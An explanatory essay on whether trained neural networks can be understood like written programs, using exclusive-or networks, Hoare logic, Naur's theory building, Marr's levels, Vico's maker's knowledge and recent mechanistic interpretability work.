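# From written algorithms to learned programs: can trained neural networks be understood scientifically?

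## How a written program differs from a trained network

An artificial neural network is a computing system whose behaviour depends on a large collection of numbers, called weights, that nobody chose individually. An automatic procedure called training sets these numbers by trying the network on examples and adjusting the weights slightly whenever its answers are wrong. Such networks now translate text, recognise faces and write software, and the large language models behind chatbots contain billions of weights. The people who make these networks can describe in full how they made them, but for the most part they do not know how a finished network gets from a question to its answer.

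Unlike a trained neural network, ordinary software was written by someone, line by line, for a purpose. This difference has started a dispute over what kind of knowledge people can have of neural networks. Some hold that people can engineer networks but cannot understand them as they understand a program. Some researchers reply that the inside of a network can be studied as nature is. Others think that the possible science is about training, and still others that useful engineering does not need a full explanation. All these positions rely on a few terms from computer science and on a comparison between written and learned programs, and a very small example can introduce both.

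### "Exclusive or", written by hand

An algorithm is a finite, step-by-step procedure that turns inputs into outputs. A program is an algorithm written in a language that a machine can execute. A specification states what the program is supposed to do, so that people can judge whether the program is correct. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *The Philosophy of Computer Science* arranges these in levels, from an intention (somebody wants a job done) down through specification, algorithm and program text to machine code and the running machine. Each level is judged against the one above it, so a program that departs from its specification has a bug and has to be changed to match.

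Take "exclusive or". The specification is one sentence long: given two inputs, each true or false, the output is true when exactly one of them is true. A program for it might read:

```
def xor(a, b):
    both = a and b
    either = a or b
    return either and not both
```

Every line of the program has a purpose. The third line finds the cases where at least one input is true, but this includes one case too many. The second line identifies that extra case, and the last line removes it.

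A neural network can do the same job. It consists of units, each of which multiplies the numbers it receives by the weights on its connections and adds the results. In the simplest kind of network, a unit outputs 1 if the total exceeds a fixed threshold and 0 otherwise. A single unit of this kind cannot compute exclusive or. Each input alone would have to push the total over the threshold, so both together would push it further over, when the unit should output 0. Adding a hidden unit between the inputs and the output solves this problem.

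*Learning Internal Representations by Error Propagation* (Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams, 1985) gives a network with one hidden unit and hand-picked weights. Each input connects to the hidden unit with a weight of +1, and the hidden unit has a threshold of 1.5, so it switches on only when both inputs are active. Each input also connects directly to the output unit with a weight of +1, and the output unit has a threshold of 0.5, so either input alone switches it on. The hidden unit connects to the output unit with a weight of −2 to cancel the inputs when both are active. The output unit then receives 1 + 1 − 2 = 0, which is below its threshold. The network implements the program above using weights and thresholds, and there is a reason for the value of each one.

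### The same wiring after training

Training works by following slopes, so it needs smoother units than threshold units, whose output jumps from 0 to 1 and is flat on either side. Rumelhart and colleagues used the logistic function. A unit whose weighted inputs add up to *s* outputs 1/(1 + e^−(*s* + *b*)), which rises smoothly from near 0 to near 1 as *s* grows. The unit's bias, *b*, works like a threshold with the sign reversed, so a threshold of 1.5 corresponds to a bias of −1.5. Training adjusts the bias along with the weights.

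The loss measures how wrong the network is. It is half the square of the gap between the target and the actual output, summed over the four possible inputs. A logistic unit never reaches exactly 0 or 1, so the usual targets in these experiments were 0.1 for false and 0.9 for true. With these targets, a network that always outputs 0.5 has a loss of 0.32.

Gradient descent lowers the loss in small steps. One can picture the loss as the height of a landscape in which every weight is a direction of travel. The procedure calculates the slope in each direction and moves each weight a little way downhill. For a weight leading into the output unit, the change is

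η × (*t* − *o*) × *o*(1 − *o*) × *x*

where *t* is the target, *o* the actual output, *x* the signal coming along that connection, and η (the learning rate) a constant that sets the size of the step. Suppose the target is 0.9, the output 0.6, the signal 1 and the learning rate 0.5. The weight then goes up by 0.5 × 0.3 × 0.24 × 1 = 0.036. A hidden unit has no target of its own, so the procedure sends the output unit's error signal backwards through the connections, in proportion to their weights. Rumelhart, Hinton and Williams (1986), in *Learning representations by back-propagating errors*, gave the method the name it still has, back-propagation. Nothing in the arithmetic refers to "both" or "either". The starting weights are small random numbers, since units that began with identical weights would go on receiving identical corrections.

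In the 1985 experiment, 558 passes through the four cases produced the weights in the right-hand column below.

| Number | Hand-set value | Why it has that value | Value after training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Each input to hidden unit | +1 | counts the active inputs | −6.4 |
| Bias of hidden unit | −1.5 | on only when both inputs are active | +2.2 |
| Each input to output unit | +1 | either input alone is enough | −4.2 |
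| Hidden unit to output unit | −2 | cancels the case of two active inputs | −9.4 |
| Bias of output unit | −0.5 | off when nothing is active | +6.3 |

The trained network works. It outputs about 0.10 when both inputs are 0, about 0.88 when exactly one is 1, and about 0.11 when both are 1. Its loss is roughly 0.0006. But six of its seven numbers have the opposite sign from those in the hand-set network, and the table has no column of reasons for them. The only true explanation for the value −6.4 is that the number stood there when training stopped. Rumelhart and colleagues trained networks on this problem hundreds of times, sometimes with a second hidden unit. Twice the process stuck at weights that gave 0.5 for two of the four inputs, and those failures can't be traced to faulty reasoning either.

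The network has only seven numbers, so a patient reader can still work out how it works, as Rumelhart and colleagues did. The hidden unit comes on when neither input is active, and then switches the output off. The direct connections switch the output off when both inputs are active. In every other case, the output unit's large positive bias keeps it on. The network is roughly a mirror image of the hand-set one, whose hidden unit detects "both" instead of "neither".

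A reader can check this account by an intervention, which means changing or removing an internal part to see what depends on it. The two networks give the same four answers when intact, but holding the hidden unit at 0 causes a different error in each. In the trained network, the answer for two inactive inputs rises from 0.10 to 0.998, while the other three answers barely change. In the hand-set network, the answer for two active inputs becomes wrong instead.

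Training may also produce a procedure that nobody had in mind. Rumelhart and colleagues trained a network to decide whether a string of six binary digits reads the same in both directions, and found to their surprise that two hidden units were always enough. They had to study the weights to explain why. For each hidden unit, the weights on mirrored positions were equal in size and opposite in sign, so a symmetric string gave a total of exactly zero. The weights on each side of the midpoint were in the ratio 1:2:4, so each of the eight possible half-strings gave a different total and could be cancelled only by its mirror image. The researchers thought this solution much more elegant than those they had considered themselves.

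### Every number known, and the network not understood

Anyone who has a trained network can read each weight exactly, copy it, and change it at will. Researchers can make exact observations, repeat experiments perfectly, and intervene at any point in the computation to any precision. Ayonrinde and Jaburi (2025) point out in *A Mathematical Philosophy of Explanations in Mechanistic Interpretability* that this is unusual, because other sciences have to work with imprecise instruments. But this access does not by itself provide understanding. The seven numbers in the table were available before anyone saw that the hidden unit detects "neither". To see this, someone had to propose a description that the numbers do not contain and then check it against them.

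Size makes this far harder. Gyges writes in *Do we understand how neural networks work?* that each word of a large language model's reply depends on every word of the request, the reply so far, a small random factor and millions or billions of weights, and that no one can hold all of that in mind. But size cannot be the whole explanation, because large written programs are also hard to follow, and the trained exclusive-or network lacks reasons even though it has only seven numbers.

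Petricek (2020), in *Is deep learning a new kind of programming?*, compares what people do with written programs and trained networks. Running them is much the same, since a machine carries out a sequence of instructions either way. Making them is plainly different, and understanding and verifying them differ in less obvious ways. A programmer can prove, perhaps with great effort, that a written program meets its specification. For a network, one can verify that the machine multiplies and adds correctly, but it is much harder to prove what all that arithmetic accomplishes. Part of this difficulty is hidden when a network learns exclusive or, because four examples cover every possible input and a low loss on them is as good as meeting the specification, but no list of examples covers everything a person might type to a chatbot.

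### Marr's three levels

Marr's (1982) work on vision provides terms for describing what is missing. Marr, a neuroscientist who also worked on computer vision, held that fully understanding any information-processing device requires answers at three levels, which he explained using a supermarket cash register.

The top, computational level describes what a device computes and why. A cash register adds rather than multiplies because of what shoppers and shopkeepers expect of a bill: buying nothing costs nothing, the order of the goods makes no difference, paying for two piles separately comes to the same total as paying for them together, and returning an item cancels its price. Together these conditions define addition. The middle level describes the algorithm and the representation it works on. A register might use decimal numerals and add from the right, carrying as it goes, but Roman numerals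 would need a quite different procedure. The bottom level is the physical implementation, which can vary for the same algorithm. A child with a pencil may follow the same steps as the register's wires and transistors.

The levels constrain one another only loosely, so knowing one is not enough to work out the next. Marr compared studying perception through neurons alone to studying bird flight through feathers alone, and thought that neither could succeed. Bechtel and Shagrir (2015) also stress that these are levels of analysis, not of organisation. The middle level concerns a different question about the same machine, rather than a middle-sized part of it.

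All three versions of exclusive or are the same at the top level, because they compute the same function. The program and the hand-set network also use the same algorithm, "either and not both", but implement it differently. The trained network uses "neither" as an intermediate step, which can't be seen from its four correct answers. Marr remarked that different algorithms tend to fail in very different ways when they lose information they need, as happened when the hidden unit went silent.

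On this scheme, the puzzling level of a large network is the algorithm, which training leaves unstated. Ayonrinde and Jaburi place the matrix multiplications and the hardware at the bottom level, and judge that people know essentially all there is to know about them formally. Much of the top level is known too. In *Levels of Analysis for Large Language Models*, Ku, Campbell and colleagues (2025) observe that people define the training objective explicitly, which for a language model is chiefly to predict the next token (a word or part of a word). The scheme fits networks imperfectly, however. Ku and colleagues concede that the line between algorithm and implementation is blurred in neural networks, so explaining a network may require both levels. The objective for the whole network also doesn't specify what any one part is for.

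### Science, engineering and three kinds of understanding

In this dispute, science means explaining and predicting, and engineering means building things that work. Poser (1998), in *On Structural Differences between Science and Engineering*, describes the contrast as one between laws and rules, or know-why and know-how. A distinction in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy between models and specifications makes it sharper. A mismatch between a system and a model of it is an error in the model, while a mismatch between a system and its specification is an error in the system. A researcher who claims that a hidden unit detects "neither" is offering a model, which is wrong if the unit behaves differently. The same person may also work as an engineer, retraining the network when it fails to meet the specification that it compute exclusive or.

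The word "understand" causes more trouble, since people use it for at least three accomplishments.

One sense of understanding a neural network is knowing how to build it. People understand networks well in this sense, since they had to write the matrices, gradient descent and objective as code. But Gyges notes that nobody can read the training code and work out what poem the finished model will write on request.

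Another is predicting what the system will do, which is possible to some extent without looking inside it. Ku and colleagues describe work led by R. Thomas McCoy in which researchers reasoned from the training objective alone. They argued that a system built to predict text should do better when the correct answer is a common piece of text, even on tasks where commonness should be irrelevant. They then asked GPT-4, which OpenAI released in 2023, to count the letters in a list. It was correct 97 per cent of the time when the answer was 30, but only 17 per cent of the time when the answer was 29, a number that presumably appears less often in writing. The prediction was good, and the reasoning behind it gives part of the explanation, but it doesn't show how GPT-4 counts.

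The third accomplishment is explaining why a system behaves as it does. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define a scientific explanation as an answer to a "why" question, and for a neural network they want that answer to describe the steps the network itself goes through. A table of the four inputs and their outputs predicts the exclusive-or network's behavior perfectly but doesn't explain it. Saying that the hidden unit detects when neither input is on does explain some of that behavior, and it let us predict which answer would change when the unit was silenced. Explaining a language model's poem would require the same kind of account for billions of weights, and people disagree about whether anyone could ever give one.

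## The argument that programs are known through their designers

People usually learn how a program works from those who wrote it, either by asking them or by reading the names, comments and manuals they left behind. The most pessimistic view of neural networks is that if knowledge of a program comes from its designers, and nobody designed the inside of a trained network, then there is nobody to get that knowledge from. Most of the ideas behind this argument are older than the networks it is now applied to. Some come from two computer scientists writing about conventional software, and others from a philosopher's remarks on chess computers and a treatise published in Naples in 1710.

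### Deducing what a program does from its text

Hoare (1969), in *An Axiomatic Basis for Computer Programming*, called programming an exact science because everything a program will do can in principle be deduced from its text, much as theorems of geometry are deduced from axioms. Hoare wrote P {Q} R to mean that if statement P is true before program Q starts, then R is true when Q finishes. P gives the conditions for using the program properly, and R describes what the program should achieve.

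One of Hoare's examples divides a whole number *x* by another, *y*, using repeated subtraction. In the notation of the exclusive-or program, it reads:

```
r = x
q = 0
while y <= r:
    r = r - y
    q = q + 1
```

To divide 17 by 5, the program keeps subtracting 5 until less than 5 remains. *r* goes from 17 to 12, 7 and 2 while *q* counts up to 3, so the answer is 3 with 2 left over. A tester would try a few dozen pairs of numbers and trust the program with the rest, but Hoare proved the result for all of them, using the equation *x* = *r* + *y* × *q*. It is true at the start, when *r* equals *x* and *q* is 0. Each pass through the loop keeps it true, because subtracting *y* from *r* and adding 1 to *q* leaves the total unchanged. The loop stops only when *r* is smaller than *y*, so if the program stops, *q* is the quotient and *r* is the remainder. The "if" is needed because when *y* =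 0 the program keeps subtracting 0 and never stops. Hoare conceded that these rules cannot prove that a program finishes.

Hoare expected proofs of this kind to help explain both what a program does and why it works. The equation helps by showing what each variable is for: *r* holds what is still to be divided, and *q* counts the subtractions so far. But neither the equation nor R appears in the program's five lines. Someone has to supply them, and the programmer who had them in mind when writing the loop is best placed to do so.

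A trained network has only half of what Hoare described. Its weights and the rules of arithmetic form a complete text, from which a computer can work out the output for any input. The pessimistic argument therefore cannot rest on the claim that a network's behaviour doesn't follow from its text. But the network lacks the equation, because nobody has stated what a given hidden unit should have achieved by the time it passes on its signal, so there is nothing to prove about that unit.

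### The theory in the programmers' heads

In *Programming as Theory Building* (Naur, 1985), the Danish computer scientist Peter Naur went further. He argued that the main product of programming is a theory in the programmers' minds, which even a well-documented text leaves out, and that the text and its manuals are by-products. Naur took this sense of "theory" from the philosopher Gilbert Ryle. A person has a theory of an activity if they can do it well and also explain it, justify it and answer questions about it.

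The evidence came from practice. In one case, group A had written a good compiler, a program that translates other programs into instructions for a particular machine, and group B wanted to extend it to a slightly larger language on a different computer. Group B received the annotated text, extensive written discussion of the design, and personal advice from group A, which proved essential. In several major cases, group B proposed patches that would have destroyed the compiler's power and simplicity, even though its structure already had facilities for the job and the documents discussed them at length. Group A spotted these cases instantly and suggested simple solutions. Other programmers later took over the extended compiler without group A's guidance. About ten years on, the original structure was still visible, but shapeless additions had made it ineffective.

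Naur's other case was a system of about 200,000 lines for monitoring industrial production. The programmers who installed it and traced its faults had worked on it since the design stage. They relied almost entirely on what they already knew and on the annotated program text, and couldn't think of any other documents that would help them. Programmers at the customers' sites had the documents and full guidance, but still regularly ran into difficulties that the first group easily resolved.

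According to Naur, programmers who have the theory can do three things that no document can do for them: say which aspect of the world each part of the program matches, justify why each part is as it is, and see how a new demand resembles what the program already does and so where a change belongs. He held that a program dies when the team that has its theory breaks up. It may still run and produce useful results, and its death shows only when somebody wants a change that nobody can make intelligently. Naur considered it "strictly impossible" to re-establish the theory from documentation alone, and advised discarding the old program text and letting a new team solve the problem afresh.

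By this standard a trained network is dead from the start, even though it runs and is useful, because no team ever held the theory of it. Engineers can change its behaviour with more training, but they can't work out from a plan of the network where the change belongs, as group A could with its compiler.

Two stories are weak evidence for a claim of impossibility, and Naur had no controlled study, though in the same article he criticises published reports on programming methods for that lack. He also claimed only that nobody can recover the designers' own theory. He allowed that a new team might, with much time and frustration, build a theory to fit an old program, but warned that it would probably differ from the original. Nobody had such a theory of a trained network to begin with, so someone who worked out one that fitted would have no original to recover.

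### Predicting a machine from its design

Knowing a machine's design also lets people predict its behavior without examining its insides. Dennett (1971), in *Intentional Systems*, gave this method its usual name, the design stance. Someone who takes it breaks a system into functional parts and assumes that each part will do its task properly. A radio engineer takes this stance when reading a wiring diagram, as does a typist who expects the bell to ring as the carriage nears the margin without knowing what the bell is made of. The parts may be large or small. Someone may divide a chess computer into a component that generates strategies and another that tests their consequences, or into transistors and switches.

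Dennett contrasted the design stance with two others. A person taking the physical stance works out how an object will behave from its actual state and the laws of nature, which is the only way to predict a breakdown. A person taking the intentional stance treats a computer as rational, identifies the best move given its goals and information, and expects it to make that move.

Dennett remarked in passing that not every diagram is a design, because a diagram may carry no information about what its elements do. A complete chart of a network's units and weights is such a diagram. It shows every connection but not what any part does, so nobody can use it to predict the network's behavior by assuming that each part will perform its function.

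But Dennett's article only partly supports the pessimist. In 1971 the best chess computers had already become too complex for their designers to view from the design stance, so designing something doesn't guarantee that you can predict it. Dennett also mentioned functions "intended or observed", and applied the stance to a plant, which puts out denser foliage after heavy pruning.

### Whether the purpose is part of the algorithm

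If knowing a program includes knowing its purpose, it matters whether the purpose can be worked out from the program's steps. A thought experiment by the philosopher Jerry Fodor, based on an idea of Georges Rey's, suggests that it cannot. Fodor imagined one computer simulating the Six Day War of 1967 and another simulating a game of chess, with both going through exactly the same internal steps. *On the Relation of Computing to the World* (Rapaport, 2015) adds a real case that comes close, a method for analysing X-ray measurements that also solves Sudoku puzzles after a few modifications. Is there one algorithm in such a case, or two?

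Whether the war game and the chess game are one algorithm or two depends on what the description of an algorithm has to include. Robin Hill, a former student of Rapaport's, holds that the description should have the form "To achieve goal G, do P", because a prospective user needs some understanding of the task as well as the instructions. On this view the games are two algorithms because their goals differ. They would be one algorithm if the description only had to include "Do P".

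Rapaport leans towards the shorter form and supports it with an embarrassing memory. Before teaching a class on spreadsheets, which he had never used, he asked an assistant to show him how they worked. She told him to put a number in one cell, another number in a second, and a certain formula in a third. He got the right sum without knowing that he was adding. When she told him, he asked why she had not said so at the start. Knowing the purpose of the steps helps a person understand them, but a person or machine can carry them out without knowing it.

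Rapaport borrows an example from the philosopher Christopher Peacocke that is closer to the situation of someone facing a trained network. A machine reads a row of strokes and writes a copy of the row after it, so one stroke becomes two and two become four. Suppose a traveller finds it in the desert. The traveller can establish beyond doubt that it copies strokes, but it does arithmetic only for someone who has settled which number each row stands for. If *n* strokes stand for the number *n*, the machine doubles. Some textbooks instead use *n* + 1 strokes for *n*, so that zero has a mark of its own, and under that convention the same machine turns *n* into 2*n* + 1. If that convention holds for the input and the plain one for the output, the result is 2*n* + 2. Rapaport concludes that the question "Which machine is this?" has one answer, given by the machine's instructions, while "What does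 it do?" has that answer plus another for every interpretation.

Designers normally settle such questions by stating their purposes in the program's text. Karel, a simulated robot used to teach programming, can turn only left, so a programmer may group three left turns under the name "turnright". Karel still turns left three times, but anyone reading the program now knows why. Stuart Shapiro, a colleague of Rapaport's, recommends writing the whole purpose into the conditions that must be true before and after the program runs, which are Hoare's P and R. Training leaves no such names or conditions inside a network, so its parts have no stated purposes even when the purpose of the whole is clear.

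### Knowing what one has made

This argument draws on a much older idea, that makers have a special knowledge of what they make. Its best-known proponent, Giambattista Vico, a professor of rhetoric in Naples, held in his 1710 treatise that the true and the made are interchangeable. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Giambattista Vico (1668—1744)*, he was arguing against the followers of Descartes, who looked for certainty in nature and thought human culture uncertain. Vico held that people can understand laws, languages and institutions because people made them, but that only God, who made the natural world, can know it.

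Esposito (2025), in *Vico and the Maker's Knowledge Tradition*, traces the idea from ancient Greek medicine to the present. In 2010 the J. Craig Venter Institute encoded a version of it, "What I cannot build, I cannot understand", in the genes of the first synthetic bacterial cell. The institute had taken the sentence from the blackboard the physicist Richard Feynman left at his death. According to Esposito, Vico thought that people could predict and control natural phenomena but never fully understand them. The pessimist holds the same view of neural networks, but doesn't credit their plan to anyone, even God.

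*What a maker's knowledge could be* (Floridi, 2016) uses an example to show how a maker's knowledge differs from an onlooker's. Alice puts two spoonfuls of sugar in Bob's coffee while he is out of the room. She knows the coffee is sweet without tasting it, because she sweetened it on purpose. Bob has to taste it or ask. Once he has tasted it, he knows the same fact as Alice, and they differ only in how they can account for it.

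The example helps answer the objection that people do make neural networks. Alice knows what she set out to do and succeeded in doing, but not the pattern the sugar grains made as they sank. Engineers who train a network likewise know the wiring, the examples and the objective, because they chose them. To find out that a particular weight is −6.4, they have to look, as Bob does. *A defence of constructionism* (Floridi, 2011), an earlier article by Floridi, also requires more than the ability to build. Someone who knows a thing can build it and can place the resulting information in the network of relations that account for it. Running a training procedure meets only the first of these requirements.

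### The argument in steps

Put together, these sources yield the following argument.

1. To know a program is to know what it is for and how each part serves that purpose.
2. People get this knowledge from those who specified and built the program.
3. Nobody specified or built the inside of a trained network.
4. So nobody knows the inside of a trained network as people know a program.

The first step draws on Naur's description of programmers who can justify every part of a program, and on Dennett's description of functional parts that each have a task. Rapaport's spreadsheet example weakens this step a little because it shows that someone can know the steps of a procedure without knowing its purpose, but that person plainly knows less than a programmer. Naur's two cases and the coffee cup example support the second step. Both steps can be challenged, most obviously because people talk about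 the functions of hearts and leaves, which nobody designed.

The third step depends on how training works. The two exclusive-or networks illustrate it, because only the one set by hand came with a reason for each number.

### From "nobody knows" to "there is nothing to know"

The fourth step is the weak conclusion. It describes what people know now, and it would stop being true of a given network once somebody figured out how that network works. The strong conclusion is that there is no such knowledge to be found, and that people will only ever be able to build networks, test them and keep the ones that work.

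The strong conclusion doesn't follow from steps 1 to 3 without the further premise that designers are the *only* possible source of this kind of knowledge. A cardiologist doesn't know the heart as a programmer knows a program, since nobody wrote a specification for it, but can still explain what the valves do. Floridi notes that some philosophers have read the maker's principle restrictively, to mean that people can know only what they make. The coffee cup example is evidence against that restriction, because Bob finds out about the sugar too.

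Vico also offers the argument only doubtful support. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy says that Vico does not appear to have limited human truth to what humans make. Daboin, in *Vico on the Meaning and Nature of Scientific Cognition*, describes Vico's 1710 treatise as meant to serve experimental physics. Esposito explains that an experiment is itself a kind of making, because people who reproduce a natural phenomenon repeat on a tiny scale what God did, and so grasp part of it.

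A defender of the restriction can read it in two ways. The first is that the reasons for a network's parts exist but we cannot know them, just as Vico thought we could not know the reasons for nature. This is hard to maintain when anyone can inspect every weight and rerun the network at will. The second is that there are no reasons to find, because a part has a purpose only if somebody intended one. On this view, the number −6.4 has a history but no purpose, because nobody intended anything by it.

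The second reading is the better one for the pessimist, and Fodor's two computers and the stroke machine give it some support. If the same steps can count as a war or a chess game, and the designer's intention determines which, then nothing determines what the steps of a system without a designer count as. Two investigators could give different accounts of what a hidden unit is for, and both could fit the steps equally well. Neither account would be wrong, but neither would be a discovery, because there would be no fact about the unit's purpose to find. Researchers who offered such accounts would be doing what Naur's new team does with a dead program, inventing a theory to fit a text.

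But this reasoning doesn't prove the pessimist's conclusion. Fodor stipulates that the war and the chess game share every internal step, even though their symbols stand for different things outside the machine. People can therefore test whether an account of those steps is right, whatever anyone intended. For example, someone who said that the hidden unit in the trained exclusive-or network responds to "both" rather than "neither" would have predicted the wrong error when the unit was held at zero. One network with seven numbers shows only that the restriction has an exception. We don't yet know whether the same can be done for billions of weights, but researchers who study networks as biologists study organisms hope that experiments can do much of it.

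Even if no one could ever know a network as people know programs, there might be other scientific knowledge of it, such as laws that describe how training proceeds. To reach the strong conclusion that only engineering by trial remains, the pessimist also has to rule out such knowledge, and nothing in Hoare, Naur, Dennett or Vico does so.

### What recent writers accept

Several recent writers on AI risk rely on parts of the argument. *Why does gradient descent matter?* (2025) states the third step most plainly. It is a page of the online supplement to *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, in which Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares argue that superhuman AI would be likely to kill everyone. AI researchers write readable code, but that code adjusts the numbers, and the finished AI consists of the numbers. The supplement traces a common quarrel to this distinction. When told that nobody understands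 what goes on inside an AI, some engineers take it to mean that nobody understands how to train one, and they are indignant because they have spent years learning how to do so from their own and their colleagues' experiments. The supplement draws the weak conclusion that very little is known about how AIs work inside, though experts may know a great deal about how to grow them.

In *Search versus design*, Flint (2020) tries to explain why people can understand the products of design so much better than the products of search. Designers alternate between construction, which means putting pieces together until something works, and factorisation, which means rearranging the result into parts that each have a simple and accurate story. For instance, the story for a gradient descent routine is "give this an objective and a starting point, and it returns the best value nearby", which lets its user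 forget the details. Designers develop each part together with its story, and will reject a part that works if no simple story fits it. Search, which includes the training of neural networks, is construction without factorisation. It tries things, scores them and keeps the better ones, but the score doesn't measure whether anyone could understand the result.

Flint's example is a program that sorts whole numbers by size. The task is ideal for training, since correct examples are unlimited and everyone agrees on what "sorted" means. Even if a trained network passed every test, Flint would not use it where a single mistake could kill people, because the tests have a longest list and a largest number, and the network might fail beyond them. Similarly, aviation regulators don't approve an aircraft on test flights alone, but also ask the manufacturer to describe each subsystem and how it works.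 To trust the sorting network, Flint would write down in rough code what each piece seemed to do, then check whether the pieces together formed a correct method of sorting.

Flint proposes to do this, so he can't think it impossible, and he too accepts only the weak conclusion. He does expect the work to be very hard, because nearly all possible programs are tangled and a process that doesn't aim for tidy ones will almost never produce one. This argument would be decisive if training picked programs at random. But gradient descent doesn't, and the network that Rumelhart and colleagues trained to recognise symmetrical strings was tidier than anything they had thought of. How often that happens has to be found by observation, not by counting possible programs. Flint wishes success to the researchers who take trained networks apart, but he has more hope for automating design, so that computers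 would produce systems and their explanations together.

Nate Soares had taken up the subject two years before the book, in *AI as a science, and three obstacles to alignment strategies* (Soares, 2023), which begins "AI used to be a science". Soares writes that researchers in the field's early decades tried to find a working theory of thought and failed, and that most of their successors gave up the ambition and trained enormous networks on enormous amounts of data instead. Soares does not draw the strong conclusion from this. He describes the study of networks' insides as a foundation for a possible future science of artificial minds, and one of the essay's slogans is "make AI a science again". He expects that anyone who could see how language models compute their answers would find a horrifying mess of coincidences and makeshift tricks. Researchers could still study such a mess.

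Soares also says what would convince him that people had come to understand trained systems. They would be able to hand-write small programs that do part of what those systems do and that nobody could write before, and they would predict strange failures before running into them. The first test turns Vico's principle into a research goal, since people would show that they understood the learned program by making it themselves.

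A reader who commented on the essay thought it had the history backwards. The commenter found it odd to say that AI became less scientific just when there were working systems to study, after decades in which theories had been accepted or rejected largely on the reputation of whoever proposed them. The commenter compared this with the Wright brothers, who at first trusted the published figures on aerodynamics, learned from their gliders that many were wrong, and collected their own.

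## The case for studying networks as nature is studied

Biologists have learned a great deal about how organisms work through dissection and experiment, without a designer to consult. Some researchers want to study neural networks in the same way. They agree with the pessimist that nobody designed the inside of a trained network, and conclude that researchers will have to investigate how it works.

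The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati described the change in a column for Communications of the ACM (2022). AI had always fallen between engineering, which designs systems for particular functions, and science, which looks for regularities in nature. By 2022 researchers were probing large models almost as if they were alien organisms. They had found, for example, that the language model GPT-3 answered reasoning questions better if the request included the words "Let's think step by step". Engineers don't usually discover what their products can do, and Kambhampati remarked that civil engineers don't celebrate finding that a bridge has abilities they never designed. He expected the study of these systems to become an "ersatz" natural science, in which people observe what a system seems able to do, remove a part here and there, and work out roughly how to get good performance from it.

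Computer scientists would lose something by studying networks this way, because they have long hoped to build provably correct systems. Kambhampati recalled a 2003 lecture in which Leslie Lamport, a Turing Award winner, warned that if computing came to belong to biology instead of logic, people would end up in a world of homeopathy and faith healing. Lamport was worried mostly about complex software that people had written.

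In *The Urgency of Interpretability* (2025), Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, repeats a favorite saying of his co-founder Chris Olah, that AI systems of this kind are "grown more than they are built". Amodei compares training them to growing a plant. A gardener chooses the species, water, light and trellis, which roughly determine where the plant grows but not its exact shape. Developers likewise set the conditions for training, and the network's internal mechanisms emerge from them. The comparison is a reason to investigate networks, but it doesn't show that the investigation will succeed.

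### A strange science

Interpretability is the study of how trained networks work inside, and Ayonrinde and Jaburi call it a strange science. Its objects are artificial, since people made them, and formal, since a network is a mathematical function. People normally study formal objects by proving theorems about them, but interpretability researchers make observations, form conjectures and try to refute them. Unlike physicists, who look for the mathematics that describes their observations, they already have the network's exact mathematical description and have to experiment to understand what it does.

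Researchers who study neural networks look for features, which are properties of the input that a network represents internally, such as the presence of a curve in a photograph. A feature often doesn't correspond to any single unit (also called a neuron) or weight, so researchers can't observe it directly. They have to propose that it exists and test the proposal, as physicists did with subatomic particles.

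Ayonrinde and Jaburi expect trained networks to be explainable because they generalise, meaning that they succeed on inputs that were not in their training data. A network can do this only if its training examples contain regularities and it has learned some of them. Regularities make a short description possible. For example, one equation and a starting position can replace a long list of an ideal pendulum's positions over an hour. A network trained on randomised data can memorise its examples but never learns to generalise. A network that generalises must therefore contain some of the structure of its data, and the steps by which it uses that structure explain its answers. Ayonrinde and Jaburi say that in this sense the network already contains an explanation of its own behaviour, which the researcher's job is to extract. They call this the network's "ur-explanation" and argue that each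 network has only one.

To extract it, researchers need a way to tell when a pattern of internal activity represents something. Ayonrinde and Jaburi adapt three tests from the philosopher Jacqueline Harding, which the exclusive-or network with trained weights can illustrate. First, the activity must carry information about the property. The hidden unit's activity does, since its value is 0.90 when neither input is active and almost 0 otherwise. Second, the network must use that information. It does, because holding the unit at 0 ruined one of the four answers. Third, the activity must be able to misrepresent the property. If we force the hidden unit to 0.90 when exactly one input is active, the output falls from 0.88 to about 0.002, as though neither input were active.

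### Matching the steps as well as the answers

Two networks can give the same answers by different steps, as the exclusive-or networks do, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish two kinds of faithfulness. An explanation is behaviourally faithful if it gives the same outputs as the network. It is explanatorily faithful, over some range of inputs, to the extent that its intermediate values for each layer closely match the network's own.

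Suppose someone explains the trained exclusive-or network with the program "either and not both". The explanation is behaviourally faithful, because the program and the network agree on all four inputs. But it implies that the hidden unit detects "both", and the unit's values, calculated from the trained weights, don't match that.

| Active inputs | Hidden unit in the trained network | Expected if it detects "both" | Expected if it detects "neither" |
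|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.90 | 0 | 1 |
| One | 0.01 | 0 | 0 |
| Two | 0.00 | 1 | 0 |

The "neither" account comes close in every row, while "both" is badly wrong in two of them.

Nobody can check a large network on every input, so Ayonrinde and Jaburi borrow an argument that philosophers use to defend belief in electrons. Physicists can't see electrons, but their theories predict new observations so well that it would be a miracle if the theories were far from the truth. Similarly, a network's success on new data would be a miracle if nothing inside it corresponded to the world. And if a researcher's explanation correctly predicts the activity in each layer, even when the researcher intervenes on the network, it would be a miracle if the explanation had nothing to do with what the network does.

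The argument applies better to the researcher's explanation of a network than to the network itself. A network may predict well by using an accidental cue, such as the background of a photograph, as long as the cue remains reliable in the new data. Ayonrinde and Jaburi accept that some networks rely on memorised answers or collections of faulty rules of thumb. But researchers can still discover these faulty rules, because they are mechanisms too.

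### Four marks of a mechanistic explanation

Mechanistic interpretability is the branch of the field that looks for causal mechanisms. Kowalska and Kwaśnicka (2025), in *Unboxing the Black Box*, describe it as translating a network's inner computations into algorithms people can understand. Ayonrinde and Jaburi define it as the search for explanations that are model-level, ontic, causal-mechanistic and falsifiable.

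A model-level explanation is about the network itself. It does not cover the rest of a chatbot, which includes a procedure for choosing words from the network's output and may include search tools or other networks working with it. An ontic explanation refers only to things that exist. Saying that a pen fell off a desk because the aether pushed a bottle and the bottle pushed the pen describes a chain of causes, but it is not an ontic explanation, because the aether does not exist.

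A causal-mechanistic explanation goes from cause to effect without gaps. For example, a metal rod gets longer in the heat because its atoms vibrate more vigorously and so move further apart on average. Saying that the rod gets longer because all metals do cites a law but leaves out the mechanism. Finally, an explanation is falsifiable if it leads to predictions that could turn out wrong.

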